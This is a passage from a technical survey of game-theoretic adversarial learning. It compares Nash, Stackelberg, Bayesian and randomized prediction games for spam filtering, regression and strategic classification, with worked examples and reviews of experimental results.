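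Committing first cannot hurt the learner here, because it could commit to the Nash weight. The sender's only best response would then be the Nash response, giving the learner a cost of 0.640, so the learner's cost under its best commitment is at most 0.640. The same argument works in any prediction game that has a Nash equilibrium and in which the data generator has a single best response to every filter. If the data generator had several best responses, it might choose one that is worse for the learner than $\dot{D}^*$.

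A learner who commits first can choose a stronger filter rather than a milder one. If the message is legitimate and everything else stays the same, the sender's reaction helps the learner. A more negative weight encourages the sender to use more of the word, so the learner moves the weight from −0.49 at the Nash equilibrium to −0.61.

When the losses are exactly opposite, a learner who moves first also loses the shortcut of minimizing a joint cost. The learner now influences how much the senders change, so it can no longer ignore their regularizer, and the minimax solution of the joint cost is generally not the best filter to commit to.

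### Nash against Stackelberg on real mail

Brückner and Scheffer compared both kinds of filter on the four email collections from the 2012 study, with the same sample sizes and number of test periods. Both Stackelberg filters in the table use the logistic loss for the learner and differ only in the data generator's loss. The table gives the number of significant wins and losses in F-measure out of 80 comparisons.

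| | Ordinary SVM | Logistic regression | SVM for invariances | Nash logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stackelberg, logistic loss** | 69:6 | 57:5 | 30:18 | 16:14 |
| **Stackelberg, linear loss** | 54:6 | 48:6 | 23:20 | 17:33 |
| **Nash logistic regression** | 72:0 | 72:0 | 40:6 | |

The logistic Stackelberg filter and Nash logistic regression use the same pair of losses, so comparing them isolates the order of moves. The Stackelberg filter was significantly better in 16 comparisons and significantly worse in 14, with no significant difference in the other 50. Nash logistic regression beat the linear Stackelberg filter more clearly, 33 to 17, but those two models differ in the sender's loss as well as the order of moves. The logistic Stackelberg filter also beat the linear one, 23 to 10, with the same order of moves. The choice of sender loss therefore seems to have mattered more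 than who moves first.

The near-tie is weak evidence about probing. No sender had inspected any of these filters, so the test could not show how much a model designed for senders who do would help against them. The result does suggest that a provider loses little accuracy on this kind of mail by preparing for inspection. A small difference is also plausible in theory, because the two costs are close in the one-message game.

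The linear model was clearly the fastest of the game-based filters because it doesn't require solving for the shifts $\tau_i$. As with the Nash filters, the lead over ordinary training shrank as the number of training emails grew.

### A version that computers can solve exactly

Later work found a Stackelberg game whose global optimum is easy to compute. Both players have squared losses. The learner wants to predict the true value $y_i$, and the data provider wants the prediction to be some target $t_i$. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, use the example of a wine producer who alters measurements to get a higher quality score. The provider minimizes $(w \cdot \dot{x}_i - t_i)^2 + \rho_G |\dot{x}_i - x_i|^2$, and its best response leads to the prediction

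$$w \cdot \dot{x}_i = \frac{w \cdot x_i + a\, t_i}{1 + a}, \qquad a = \frac{|w|^2}{\rho_G}.$$

The learner's prediction is a weighted average of the honest prediction and the provider's target. If the honest prediction is 5, the target is 8 and $a = 0.5$, the learner predicts 6. Larger weights raise $a$, which gives the provider more influence.

The learner has to minimize the squared error of this fraction, which is not a convex problem. An earlier method by Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding found the global optimum by solving about 30 semidefinite programs, a demanding type of convex problem. Wang and colleagues showed that one semidefinite program is enough, then reduced it to a simpler type of problem. With 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, the computing time fell from 7,496 seconds to 0.37, a factor of about 20,000. Counting a matrix decomposition that takes another 0.41 seconds, the speed-up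 is closer to 10,000.

A change of variables then simplified the problem further. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, replace $w$ and $a$ with

$$u = \frac{2w}{\sqrt{\rho_G}\,(1 + a)}, \qquad s = \frac{a - 1}{a + 1}.$$

The prediction becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\rho_G}\; u \cdot x_i + (1 + s)\, t_i\right)$, which is linear in the new variables $u$ and $s$. Since $|u|^2 + s^2 = 1$, the learner now solves an ordinary least-squares problem with the solution confined to the surface of a sphere. The computing time grows almost in proportion to the number of nonzero entries in the data, which suits text, where most words are absent from most messages. On artificial data with 15,000 examples, 30,000 features and 0.1% nonzero entries, the new method took 0.24 seconds, compared with 1,082 seconds for the 2021 method.

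Neither paper tested spam filters. Squared loss is an awkward choice for them because it penalizes a spam message that scores far above the target as well as one that scores below it.

The squared loss also makes it possible to study several learners at once. In *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners*, one attacker sees all the learners' models and makes a single change to the data that it uses against all of them, as spammers do with templates. The learners play a Nash game among themselves and commit to their models before the attacker moves. In the approximate version of this game, each learner can compute its equilibrium model alone by minimizing squared error plus a penalty on $|w|^4$. The penalty grows with the number of learners, which makes sense because the attacker alters the data only once but benefits from every target.

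### Several best responses

In Brückner and Scheffer's formula, the learner assumes that the senders will choose whichever of their best responses is worst for it. This assumption makes no difference in their model, because the squared-distance penalty leaves the senders only one best response. When there are several, an optimistic learner assumes that the senders pick the one that suits it best, and a pessimistic learner assumes that they pick the one that is worst for it. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) notes that pessimism effectively adds a third level to the problem, since the learner must also find the worst of the best responses. Guan, Sow and colleagues (2025), in *AdaProx*, found almost no algorithms that provably converge for nonlinear pessimistic problems, and developed one.

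In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) built a spam model without the distance penalty. Their adversary chooses how often each word occurs and generates new spam from those frequencies instead of editing old messages. The learner trains on both the generated spam and the old mail. The adversary's cost is no longer convex in its choices, so they derive equations that a solution must satisfy under certain conditions and search for a point that satisfies them.

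The adversary can provably have several optimal settings, but the proof does not establish that pessimism changes the filter. The two settings in the proof generate the same message, so the learner's cost is the same under both.

In their tests, Benfield and colleagues trained on the 2,000 oldest messages in a collection of 68,338 emails, and on the 2,000 oldest of 3.2 million Amazon reviews, some of them fake. Unlike the F-measure, their accuracy measure gives no credit to a filter that blocks everything. On the emails, the new model generally did worse than ordinary logistic regression up to 2001. From 2003 on, it beat the 2011 Stackelberg model every year for at least one amount of generated spam. On the reviews, the 2011 model was ahead from 2004 to 2006, and the new one matched or beat it in every later year, again for at least one amount. Counting the best amount each year favors the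 new model, because a provider would have to pick the amount before seeing the results. Small amounts, between 5% and 7.5% of the spam in the training set, worked best.

The results also depended heavily on where the search started, probably because this adversary faces no penalty for changing its messages. It always gains by making suspicious words rarer and innocent ones more common, and the generator can approach the extreme but never reach it. The adversary therefore has no best response, and the search stops at a point that reflects its starting values. Benfield and colleagues got the most consistent results by starting from the word frequencies of real messages, which implicitly brings back the idea that spammers begin with what they already have.

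A later paper, *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025), restores a limit on changes to the data. In its example, a homeowner lies to a surveyor about the distance to the nearest station. Without a limit, the model would have every owner claim to live next door to the station, which nobody would believe. The paper therefore requires the altered data to have at least a minimum cosine similarity to the original. This rules out some implausible lies but doesn't cap their size. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors, so an owner could still double every number in the description.

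### Strategic classification

Computer scientists and economists study almost the same game under the name strategic classification, usually with loan or job applicants in place of spammers. In *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), a player called the Jury publishes a classifier, and then another, the Contestant, changes its own features at a cost to get a favourable decision. The Jury wants to classify people by their original features.

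How hard it is to find the best classifier depends on the cost of changing. For general costs, finding a classifier close to the best one is NP-hard, even if the Jury knows the correct decision for every person in the population and the cost behaves like an ordinary distance. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even a local optimum, a classifier that no small change improves, cannot be found in polynomial time unless the complexity classes P and PLS are the same, and most researchers believe they are different. These results concern the hardest cases. They don't apply to the least-squares game because its costs are so regular that the best response has a simple formula.

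### Speed decides who leads

In all these models, the learner leads because it publishes a classifier and the other side reacts. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the order depends on how often each side adapts. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to find their best response, and the email provider leads. If the provider retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week, an email written to beat today's filter will mostly be screened by later versions. Spammers then do best by choosing the emails that lead to the retrained filter that favours them most, which makes them the leaders.

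Brückner and Scheffer had dismissed games in which the data generator leads, because an adversary would be unlikely to announce its plans. But a provider that retrains quickly doesn't need an announcement, because it can observe the new mail. Zrnic and colleagues prove that play reaches the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the slower side leads, provided that one side adapts sufficiently faster than the other and both learn sensibly from experience.

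They also find cases in which both sides prefer the learner to follow. In one, applicants can shift their features by up to 2 units to raise a predicted score, and the learner fits a linear regression. If the learner leads, it expects the full shift and gives the informative feature a weight of only 0.2 instead of 1. The applicants gain $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$, and manipulation leaves the learner with a loss of 0.4. If the applicants lead, they shift by only 1 unit, which keeps the feature informative enough for the learner to give it a weight of 0.5. The applicants then gain 0.5, and the learner's loss falls to 0.25.

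The one-message spam game gives the opposite result. If the sender leads, it disguises the message down to $x' \approx 0.534$ so that the learner relies less on the word. The learner's cost is then 0.660 and the sender's 0.242, and both would be lower if the learner led. Even the sign of the effect depends on the costs, so a provider would have to work it out for its own case before choosing how often to retrain.

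### Where repeated retraining settles

Most providers do not solve a game at all. They retrain on recent mail, the senders adapt, and the providers retrain again:

$$w_{t+1} = \arg\min_{w}\, \theta_L(w, R(w_t)).$$

If this process settles at some $w$, the filter and the mail are best responses to each other, so they form a Nash equilibrium. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the general problem of predictions that change the data they are about, and calls such a $w$ performatively stable. The filter with the lowest cost after the senders have reacted is performatively optimal, and corresponds to the Stackelberg equilibrium.

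In the one-message game, retraining starts from the ordinary weight of 0.401 and then gives 0.275, 0.321, 0.305 and 0.310. It converges to the Nash weight of 0.309 rather than the Stackelberg weight of 0.238, because each round of training treats the latest mail as fixed. *Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (2024) stresses that stable points and optimal points generally differ.

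Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the senders' data move little enough when the weights change, with the error shrinking by at least a constant factor each round. The limit is the ratio of the smallest curvature of the learner's loss to the rate at which its gradient can change. A strong regularizer on either side helps, because $\rho_L$ adds curvature and $\rho_G$ dampens the senders' reaction. In the earlier game about "pills", both regularizers were weak and taking turns ended in a cycle. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) builds on a similar guarantee for several learners who retrain side by side.

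The weak reaction that makes retraining converge also limits the gap between the learner's cost at the stable point and its cost at the Stackelberg equilibrium. Perdomo and colleagues bound this gap, and the bound shrinks to zero as the senders' sensitivity does. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) proposes closing the gap with a regularizer chosen so that retraining settles at the optimal point. In the one-message game, training with $\rho_L \approx 1.46$ instead of 1 would make the weights converge to this point, 0.238. Unlike plain retraining, finding the right $\rho_L$ requires knowing how the sender reacts.

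A Nash-like outcome also requires senders who respond to the current filter without anticipating the next one. Real senders may not respond accurately even to the current filter, because probing gives them only a rough picture of it. *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) recounts an argument by Jagadeesan and colleagues that models that assume perfectly informed responses can be brittle. They propose noisy responses instead, in which people react to a slightly wrong version of the classifier.

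## What if the learner does not know the adversary's costs?

To train a Nash or Stackelberg filter, the learner has to specify the data generator's costs. An email provider does not know what a spammer earns from a delivered message or spends to rewrite one, and Brückner and colleagues found held-out mail almost no help in choosing $\rho_G$. The filter is therefore a best response to an adversary whose costs the provider has guessed.

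Correctly guessing the adversary's costs can greatly reduce the learner's error. In *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games*, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019) used data on 4,898 white wines, each with 11 measurements and a quality score between 0 and 10. In their scenario, a rival hacks a wine brand's automatic scoring system and alters the measurements, trying to get every wine a score of 0. They compared ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, with a learner who knows exactly how much the rival cares about the scores. As the rival cared more, the error of ridge regression grew, while the informed learner's error stayed almost constant. It is an open question how much of this advantage remains when the learner has only a rough idea of the rival's costs.

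### A prior over adversaries

Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, replaced the single guess with a probability distribution, called a prior. Theirs is a regression game, so the learner predicts a number $y_i$ instead of a class, with the same squared losses and targets $t_i$ as in the least-squares Stackelberg game. The costs are

$$\theta_L(w, \dot{D}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{L,i}\, (w \cdot \dot{x}_i - y_i)^2 + \rho_L |w|^2,$$

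$$\theta_G(w, \dot{D}, c_G) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{G,i}\, (w \cdot \dot{x}_i - t_i)^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} |\dot{x}_i - x_i|^2.$$

The data generator knows its own cost factors $c_G$, but the learner knows only their prior distribution $q$. The factors no longer have to sum to 1. The penalty on changes to the data now has a fixed strength, so a large factor has the same effect as a small $\rho_G$ had before. The prior can therefore also represent the learner's uncertainty about how far the generator will move the data.

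Since the learner could be facing any of these adversaries, the data generator's side of the equilibrium is a rule $\sigma$ that assigns altered data to every possible $c_G$. A pair $(w^*, \sigma^*)$ is a Bayesian equilibrium if

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w}\, \mathbb{E}_q\left[\theta_L(w, \sigma^*(c_G))\right], \qquad \sigma^*(c_G) = \arg\min_{\dot{D}}\, \theta_G(w^*, \dot{D}, c_G) \;\text{ for every } c_G.$$

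The learner uses one set of weights against all adversaries and minimizes its average cost under a prior over $c_G$. Each adversary plays its best response to those weights. If the prior puts all its probability on one value of $c_G$, the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

The squared losses give the best response a simple formula:

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i - \frac{c_{G,i}\,(w \cdot x_i - t_i)}{1 + c_{G,i} |w|^2}\, w.$$

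The data again move along the weight vector, in the direction that brings the prediction closer to the target.

Uncertainty changes what the learner trains on. The average of a squared error is the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the prediction:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[(w \cdot \dot{x}_i - y_i)^2\right] = \left(w \cdot \mathbb{E}_q[\dot{x}_i] - y_i\right)^2 + \text{Var}_q(w \cdot \dot{x}_i).$$

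The first term is ordinary training on the average forecast. The second penalizes weight on whatever the possible adversaries would change by different amounts.

A small invented version of the wine problem shows the effect. It has one wine with one measurement, $x = 1$, and true quality $y = 1$ on a rescaled axis. The rival wants the prediction to be $t = 0$. The learner has $c_L = 1$ and $\rho_L = 0.1$, and believes the rival's factor is either 0 (no interest in tampering) or 2, with equal probability. The last column gives the learner's average cost when the rival plays the Bayesian equilibrium.

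| What the learner assumes | Weight | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| **No tampering** (ridge regression) | 0.909 | 0.334 |
| **A factor of exactly 1** (Nash) | 1.574 | 0.531 |
| **A factor of 0 or 2** (Bayesian) | 1.015 | 0.327 |

The Nash learner uses the correct average factor but treats it as certain. It expects the rival to push the measurement down to 0.29 and compensates with a large weight. Half the time the rival does nothing, and the learner then predicts 1.57 instead of 1. As a result, the Nash learner does worse in this example than ridge regression, which ignores the rival. The Bayesian learner does only slightly better than ridge regression.

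### One Bayesian equilibrium or several

Großhans and colleagues gave sufficient conditions for exactly one Bayesian equilibrium in the game with squared losses. A condition of this kind follows from the proof of Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer's Theorem 8, since the two squared losses have the same curvature. The learner has a single $w$ for all adversaries, so the products $c_{L,i}\, c_{G,i}$ in the earlier bound average over the prior, and only the mean of $c_{G,i}$ remains. There is at most one equilibrium if

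$$\rho_L > M^2 \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{L,i}\, \mathbb{E}_q[c_{G,i}],$$

where $M$ is the largest absolute value that the average of the two errors, $w \cdot \dot{x}_i - y_i$ and $w \cdot \dot{x}_i - t_i$, can take. $M$ is finite only if the players' choices are bounded, because the slope of a squared loss grows without limit. The condition is again stricter than necessary. In the one-wine example it would require $\rho_L$ to be more than 0.25, but the equilibrium is already unique at 0.1.

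For classification, the bound is simpler. If the learner in Nash logistic regression has a prior over the senders' cost factors and over $\rho_G$, the same calculation guarantees at most one equilibrium when

$$\rho_L \ge n \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{L,i}\, \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{c_{G,i}}{\rho_G}\right].$$

Suppose all messages count equally and $\rho_G$ is 4 or 16 with equal probability. The right side is then the average of 1/4 and 1/16, about 0.156. If the learner instead assumed the average value of 10, the right side would be only 0.1, so uncertainty about $\rho_G$ requires a stronger regularizer.

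The prior and the definition of equilibrium thus carry over to spam filters unchanged, but the formula for the best response does not. With logistic losses, the learner has to solve numerically for each message's new score under every adversary it considers possible. *Playing to Learn Better* (2020) adapts the game to classification differently. Its possible types are attackers of different strengths, and the learner chooses among several classifiers over repeated rounds.

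### Infinitely many adversaries

In *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, Guo, Jordan and Lin extended the theory from squared losses to any convex costs with continuous gradients. In one of their examples, both players have logistic losses, and the data generator's loss is the same as in Nash logistic regression if the target class is −1 for every message.

The difficulty is that $\sigma$ is a function. If the prior is continuous, $\sigma$ has to specify altered data for infinitely many values of $c_G$, so no finite list of numbers describes it. Guo, Jordan and Lin treat the pair $(w, \sigma)$ as a point in an infinite-dimensional space, in which the inner product of two functions is the average over the prior of the inner products of their values. The condition that no player can move downhill keeps its familiar form. A pair is a Bayesian equilibrium exactly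 when

$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[\nabla_w \theta_L \cdot (w - w^*) + \nabla_{\dot{D}}\, \theta_G \cdot \left(\sigma(c_G) - \sigma^*(c_G)\right)\right] \ge 0$$

for every permitted $w$ and $\sigma$, with both gradients taken at the equilibrium. Choosing a $\sigma$ that differs from $\sigma^*$ only for some adversaries shows that those adversaries have no downhill step either.

Uniqueness follows from strict monotonicity, as in Rosen's argument. Existence is harder to prove than before because Brouwer's theorem applies only in finite dimensions. Guo, Jordan and Lin assume monotonicity for existence as well, and also assume either that the sets of choices are compact or that the costs rise steeply enough far from the centre. A modeller therefore has to check that the particular losses and prior satisfy monotonicity before using either result.

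They also give two algorithms with guarantees:

- **For any prior,** the first algorithm computes the gradients at a point extrapolated from the last two iterates, then shrinks the result slightly towards the origin by an amount that fades over time. It needs one gradient evaluation per iteration instead of the extragradient method's two. If the pseudo-gradient is strictly monotone and changes at a limited rate, the average squared distance to the equilibrium goes to zero, but the theorem does not say how fast.
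- **For a prior with finitely many adversaries,** the second algorithm draws one adversary at random in each iteration, according to the prior, and updates only the weights and that adversary's data. The computation per iteration does not grow with the number of adversaries. Under a stronger form of monotonicity, the expected squared distance after $t$ iterations is at most proportional to $1/t$, so ten times as many iterations reduce this bound by a factor of ten.

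The second algorithm still has to store a full set of altered data for each possible adversary. With 400 messages, 400 coordinates per message and 100 adversaries, that is 16 million numbers.

### Computing and testing the quadratic game

Großhans and colleagues' own algorithm is a fixed-point iteration that computes the possible adversaries' responses to the current weights, averages over the prior and refits the weights. In the one-wine game, exact updates starting from ridge regression give weights of 0.909, 1.026, 1.014 and 1.015. For many continuous priors the averages have no closed form, so the implementation that Guo, Jordan and Lin tested approximates each response by a linear function of $c_G$. They describe the method as a heuristic because it is not guaranteed to converge.

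Their alternative for squared adversarial losses inserts the best-response formula into the learner's cost and minimizes the average:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_q\left[\theta_L\left(w, R(w, c_G)\right)\right],$$

where $R(w, c_G)$ is the response of the adversary with factors $c_G$. The computer draws random values of $c_G$ from the prior and follows the gradient. Guo, Jordan and Lin present this as a way to compute the Bayesian equilibrium, but it solves the Stackelberg version of the game, because the learner's choice now influences the response. In the one-wine example, the difference is large. The best weight to commit to is 0.80, below the ridge weight of 0.909, while the equilibrium weight of 1.015 is above it. If the rival sees the weight before tampering, even ridge regression has a lower average cost than the equilibrium weight, 0.303 compared with 0.327.

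Großhans and colleagues compared the Bayesian equilibrium with the Nash equilibrium, the minimax strategy and ordinary linear regression. Guo, Jordan and Lin used a similar set-up on the public collection of 4,601 emails, with spam labelled 1 and legitimate mail 0. They repeated the test on ten random splits, each with 500 messages for training and 500 for testing. For each split, they altered the test messages according to a Bayesian equilibrium, with 500 draws of the cost factors. For the Nash learner, they set the factors to their mean.

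The method that minimizes the average cost had the lowest root mean squared error, ahead of the fixed-point iteration, the Nash learner and ridge regression. The Nash learner and ridge regression did fairly well when the prior had a small variance and badly when it had a large one. This agrees with the one-wine example, where all the damage comes from treating an average as certain. But the test adversaries came from the same prior that the Bayesian learners used, so the experiment shows only how much a correct prior helps. It also measures how far predictions are from 0 and 1, not how many messages a filter sorts correctly. The experiment did not include either of the two algorithms with convergence guarantees.

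### Forecasting the attacker instead

A Bayesian game does not require the learner to know the adversary's costs, but if both players move at the same time, it assumes that the adversary knows the learner's prior. A spammer can prepare for $w^*$ only by working it out, and $w^*$ depends on what the provider believes about spammers. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) calls this assumption unrealistic and notes that methods for Bayesian games without a commonly known prior are not widely used.

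Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, apply the objection to all the work that began with Dalvi and colleagues, including both the Nash and the Stackelberg prediction games. They argue that these models require costs to be common knowledge, while attackers try to conceal this information. They propose adversarial risk analysis, which analyzes the game from one player's side only. As Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) explain in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, the analyst states beliefs about the opponent's goals, abilities, information and way of reasoning, derives a probability for each action the opponent might take, and makes the decision with the highest expected utility. The analyst does not have to find an equilibrium, and the opponent does not have to know anything about the analyst.

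*Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) contrasts two rules for a spam filter. An ordinary classifier estimates how likely a message is to be spam if its sender wrote it as it stands. An adversary-aware classifier estimates how likely it is to be spam given that it arrived in this form, possibly after tampering, which requires a forecast of the tampering. In *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach* (2019), Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues obtain this forecast by treating the attacker's preferences and beliefs as random and working out the best attack that results.

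Suppose half of all mail is spam, and a message contains both "pills" and "meeting". Before any tampering, 0.5% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail contain both words, so an ordinary filter puts the probability of spam at 1/3 and delivers the message. Another 10% of spam originally contains "pills" alone, and its senders might add "meeting". The provider simulates 1,000 spammers with different profits, editing costs and beliefs about the filter, and finds that 400 of them would profit from adding the word. It therefore expects 4.5% of spam to arrive with both words. The probability of spam rises to 4.5/5.5, or about 82%, and the filter blocks the message.

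Dalvi and colleagues' filter made the same kind of calculation, but for a single attacker whose behaviour it predicted with certainty. The forecast gives a probability instead. In this example the probability need not be accurate, because spam is the more likely explanation as long as more than 5% of these senders add the word. When Rios Insua and colleagues let an attacker add one innocent word to each spam message, a naive Bayes filter missed 50% of the spam, up from 19% without the added words.

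A weakness of this approach is that a spammer's best edit depends on the spammer's beliefs about the filter, which may depend on the spammer's beliefs about the provider's forecast, and so on without end. The analyst has to stop at some level and supply a distribution by judgement. The analyst also needs distributions of profits and editing costs, and old mail that provides little information about $\rho_G$ is unlikely to provide much about them.

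### What game theory can answer

The objection about the prior is much weaker when the learner moves first, because a spammer who can test messages against the filter does not need to know what the provider believes. The provider then minimizes its average cost over the responses of all the adversaries it considers possible, which is the problem that Guo, Jordan and Lin solved. Adversarial risk analysis leads to the same problem if the analyst expects every attacker to respond optimally. The remaining difference is that an adversarial risk analyst may include spammers who keep using old tricks out of habit, whereas each adversary in a Bayesian game makes its best response.

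An equilibrium strategy can also protect a learner against opponents who do not play their part of the equilibrium. Roussillon and Loiseau study a classification game in which the defender has a prior over several types of attacker, and each type gains what the defender loses. The game extends that of Dritsoula and colleagues, and like theirs it has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game, despite the defender's cost for false alarms. The defender's equilibrium strategy therefore maximizes its worst-case average payoff over all attacker behaviour. If attackers miscalculate or do not know the prior, the defender does at least as well as it would at equilibrium. The defender can also learn a good strategy without knowing in advance how common each type is or what legitimate data look like, although it needs bounds on how much each type can gain. This guarantee is the strongest reply to the common-knowledge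 objection, but it depends on nearly opposite interests, so it does not extend to a provider who worries about storage while spammers care about revenue.

Some newer work still looks for an equilibrium but doesn't assume that the game is common knowledge. In the network-defence game of *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), the attacker and defender each start with a conjecture about the other, which may be wrong, and revise it as they observe what happens. When learning settles, the stable outcome is a version of a Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which each player does what is best given its own conjecture. Because this equilibrium results from learning, neither player has to compute it in advance.

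Both camps favour modelling uncertainty over assuming the worst, and recent experiments give this some support. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) trained defenders by trial and error in a simulated computer network, and those that prepared for a worst-case attacker learned worse strategies. No test seems to have compared a filter based on adversarial risk analysis with a Bayesian equilibrium filter on the same later mail. The 2025 regression model by Benfield and colleagues makes weaker assumptions about the shape of the adversary's problem than earlier models did, but the learner still has to know which prediction the adversary is aiming for.

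## What if the players randomize?

In all the games so far, the learner chooses one list of weights and scores every message with it. Two fixed choices can form an equilibrium in these games because both losses are smooth and convex. But a real filter either blocks a message or delivers it, and all-or-nothing outcomes can make the game like matching pennies, where an opponent can exploit any fixed choice.

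Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that no pair of fixed choices is stable in a zero-sum game where the learner's loss is its share of mistakes and the adversary can move each data point a limited distance, at a small penalty. The adversary's best response to a fixed boundary is to move points only as far as necessary to get them misclassified, and to leave alone those that cannot reach the other side. The strip just inside the spam side then contains only legitimate mail, and the strip just outside it contains only spam. The learner's best response is to switch its labels in both strips, after which the adversary no longer gains from its moves. They also proved that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a lower worst-case risk. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed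 Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, showed that a zero-sum game of this kind always has approximate equilibria if both players may randomize.

### Randomized prediction games

*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, adds randomness to the 2012 game. The learner chooses the parameters $\eta_L$ of a probability distribution over weights, and the data generator chooses the parameters $\eta_G$ of a distribution over altered data. With Gaussian distributions, for instance, the learner chooses a mean and a standard deviation for each weight. Each player minimizes its expected cost:

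$$\bar\theta_L(\eta_L, \eta_G) = \mathbb{E}\left[\theta_L(w, \dot{D})\right], \qquad \bar\theta_G(\eta_L, \eta_G) = \mathbb{E}\left[\theta_G(w, \dot{D})\right].$$

At least one Nash equilibrium exists if the sets of permitted parameters are non-empty, compact and convex, the expected costs are continuous, and each player's expected cost is quasi-convex in that player's own parameters. Quasi-convex means that the cost at any point between two choices is no higher than at the worse of the two.

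For uniqueness, Rota Bulò and colleagues apply Rosen's test to the expected costs. Let $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_G$ be the smallest curvatures of the expected regularizers, and $h_L$ and $h_G$ those of the expected losses. Let $m$ measure how strongly each player's parameters can shift the other's gradient, averaged over the two players. If the expected costs are smooth and convex in each player's own parameters, the equilibrium is unique when

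$$(\rho_L \lambda_L + h_L)(\rho_G \lambda_G + h_G) > m^2.$$

This condition does not require the two losses to have equal curvature. If the curvatures are equal, a second condition applies to distributions such as the Gaussian, in which a random weight is its mean plus its standard deviation times a standard random number. The second condition is again a lower bound on $\rho_L \rho_G$ that depends on the slopes of the two losses, now averaged over the random draws. When the distributions shrink to single points, it becomes essentially the 2012 bound for equal cost factors.

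#### The Gaussian SVM

In the version that Rota Bulò and colleagues tested, both players randomize with Gaussian distributions and the learner uses the hinge loss. The data generator uses the hinge loss with the label reversed, so its loss is high when the filter is right. The 2012 theorem excludes the hinge loss because it has a kink, but averaging over Gaussian noise smooths out the kink.

The filter also has a constant term $b$, which the learner's regularizer does not penalize, so the conditions do not guarantee a unique equilibrium. Dropping $b$ or adding a small penalty on it would satisfy them if the regularizers were also strong enough. Rota Bulò and colleagues chose not to do this, arguing that stronger regularizers would constrain the imagined attacker or the learner, and that the resulting filter would draw a looser boundary around legitimate mail.

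To compute the expected hinge loss, they treat $s = 1 - y(w \cdot \dot{x} + b)$ as normally distributed. This is an approximation, since a product of two normal variables is not normal, but it becomes reasonable with many features. If $s$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0, s)] = \mu\, \Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\, \varphi(\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the distribution function and density of a standard normal variable. This formula has simple derivatives, so the players can follow the same extragradient method as in 2012, with means and standard deviations in place of weights and messages.

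### Tests against a different attacker

Rota Bulò and colleagues compared the randomized SVM with the ordinary SVM, the Nash SVM and the SVM for invariances on four tasks. One was the TREC 2007 spam test in which the Nash SVM did no better than an ordinary SVM. The other three used the same measure and the same kind of attacker, who knows the classifier but does not play the equilibrium. The results are averages over five repetitions, each with 1,000 training items.

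The two digit tasks use images of 784 pixels. The malware task uses 5,993 malicious and 5,951 harmless PDF files, each described by which of 114 keywords it contains. In this task, the attacker can only add keywords, because removing objects from a malicious file might break its harmful code.

| Task | Result under attack |
|---|---|
| **Digits, 1 against 3** | Randomized SVM about equal to the Nash SVM, which beats the ordinary SVM |
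| **Digits, 6 against 7** | Randomized SVM about equal to the SVM for invariances, which beats the Nash SVM |
| **Spam** | Randomized SVM and SVM for invariances more robust than the other two |
| **PDF malware** | Randomized SVM and SVM for invariances significantly more robust than the other two |

Without an attack, all four methods caught nearly all the attacking digits and did similarly well on spam. On PDF files, the two robust methods caught slightly less malware than the others when nobody attacked.

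The randomized SVM thus matched or beat the deterministic Nash SVM on every task, though the SVM for invariances did about as well on three of the four. The games used in training assumed a different attacker, but the tuning partly anticipated this attack, because Rota Bulò and colleagues chose the settings for every method that worked best against it on separate validation data.

#### How much is due to randomness?

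Rota Bulò and colleagues leave open how this robustness relates to the use of probability distributions. Their own formulas suggest that randomness contributes little. If the weights have means $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_w$, the learner's expected cost is

$$\bar\theta_L = \frac{\rho_L}{2}\left(|\mu_w|^2 + |\sigma_w|^2\right) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\, 1 - y_i(w \cdot \dot{x}_i + b))\right].$$

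A larger $\sigma_w$ raises the first term. It cannot lower the second, because with a convex loss, if a draw on one side of the mean lowers the loss, an equally distant draw on the opposite side raises it by at least as much. The learner's best response to any distribution of the data is therefore the smallest standard deviation allowed. The same argument applies to the data generator.

In the experiments, the smallest permitted variance of a weight was $10^{-6}$. At that variance, the score of a message containing 100 of the vocabulary's words has a standard deviation of about 0.01, compared with an SVM margin of 1, so the randomized filter is almost fixed at equilibrium.

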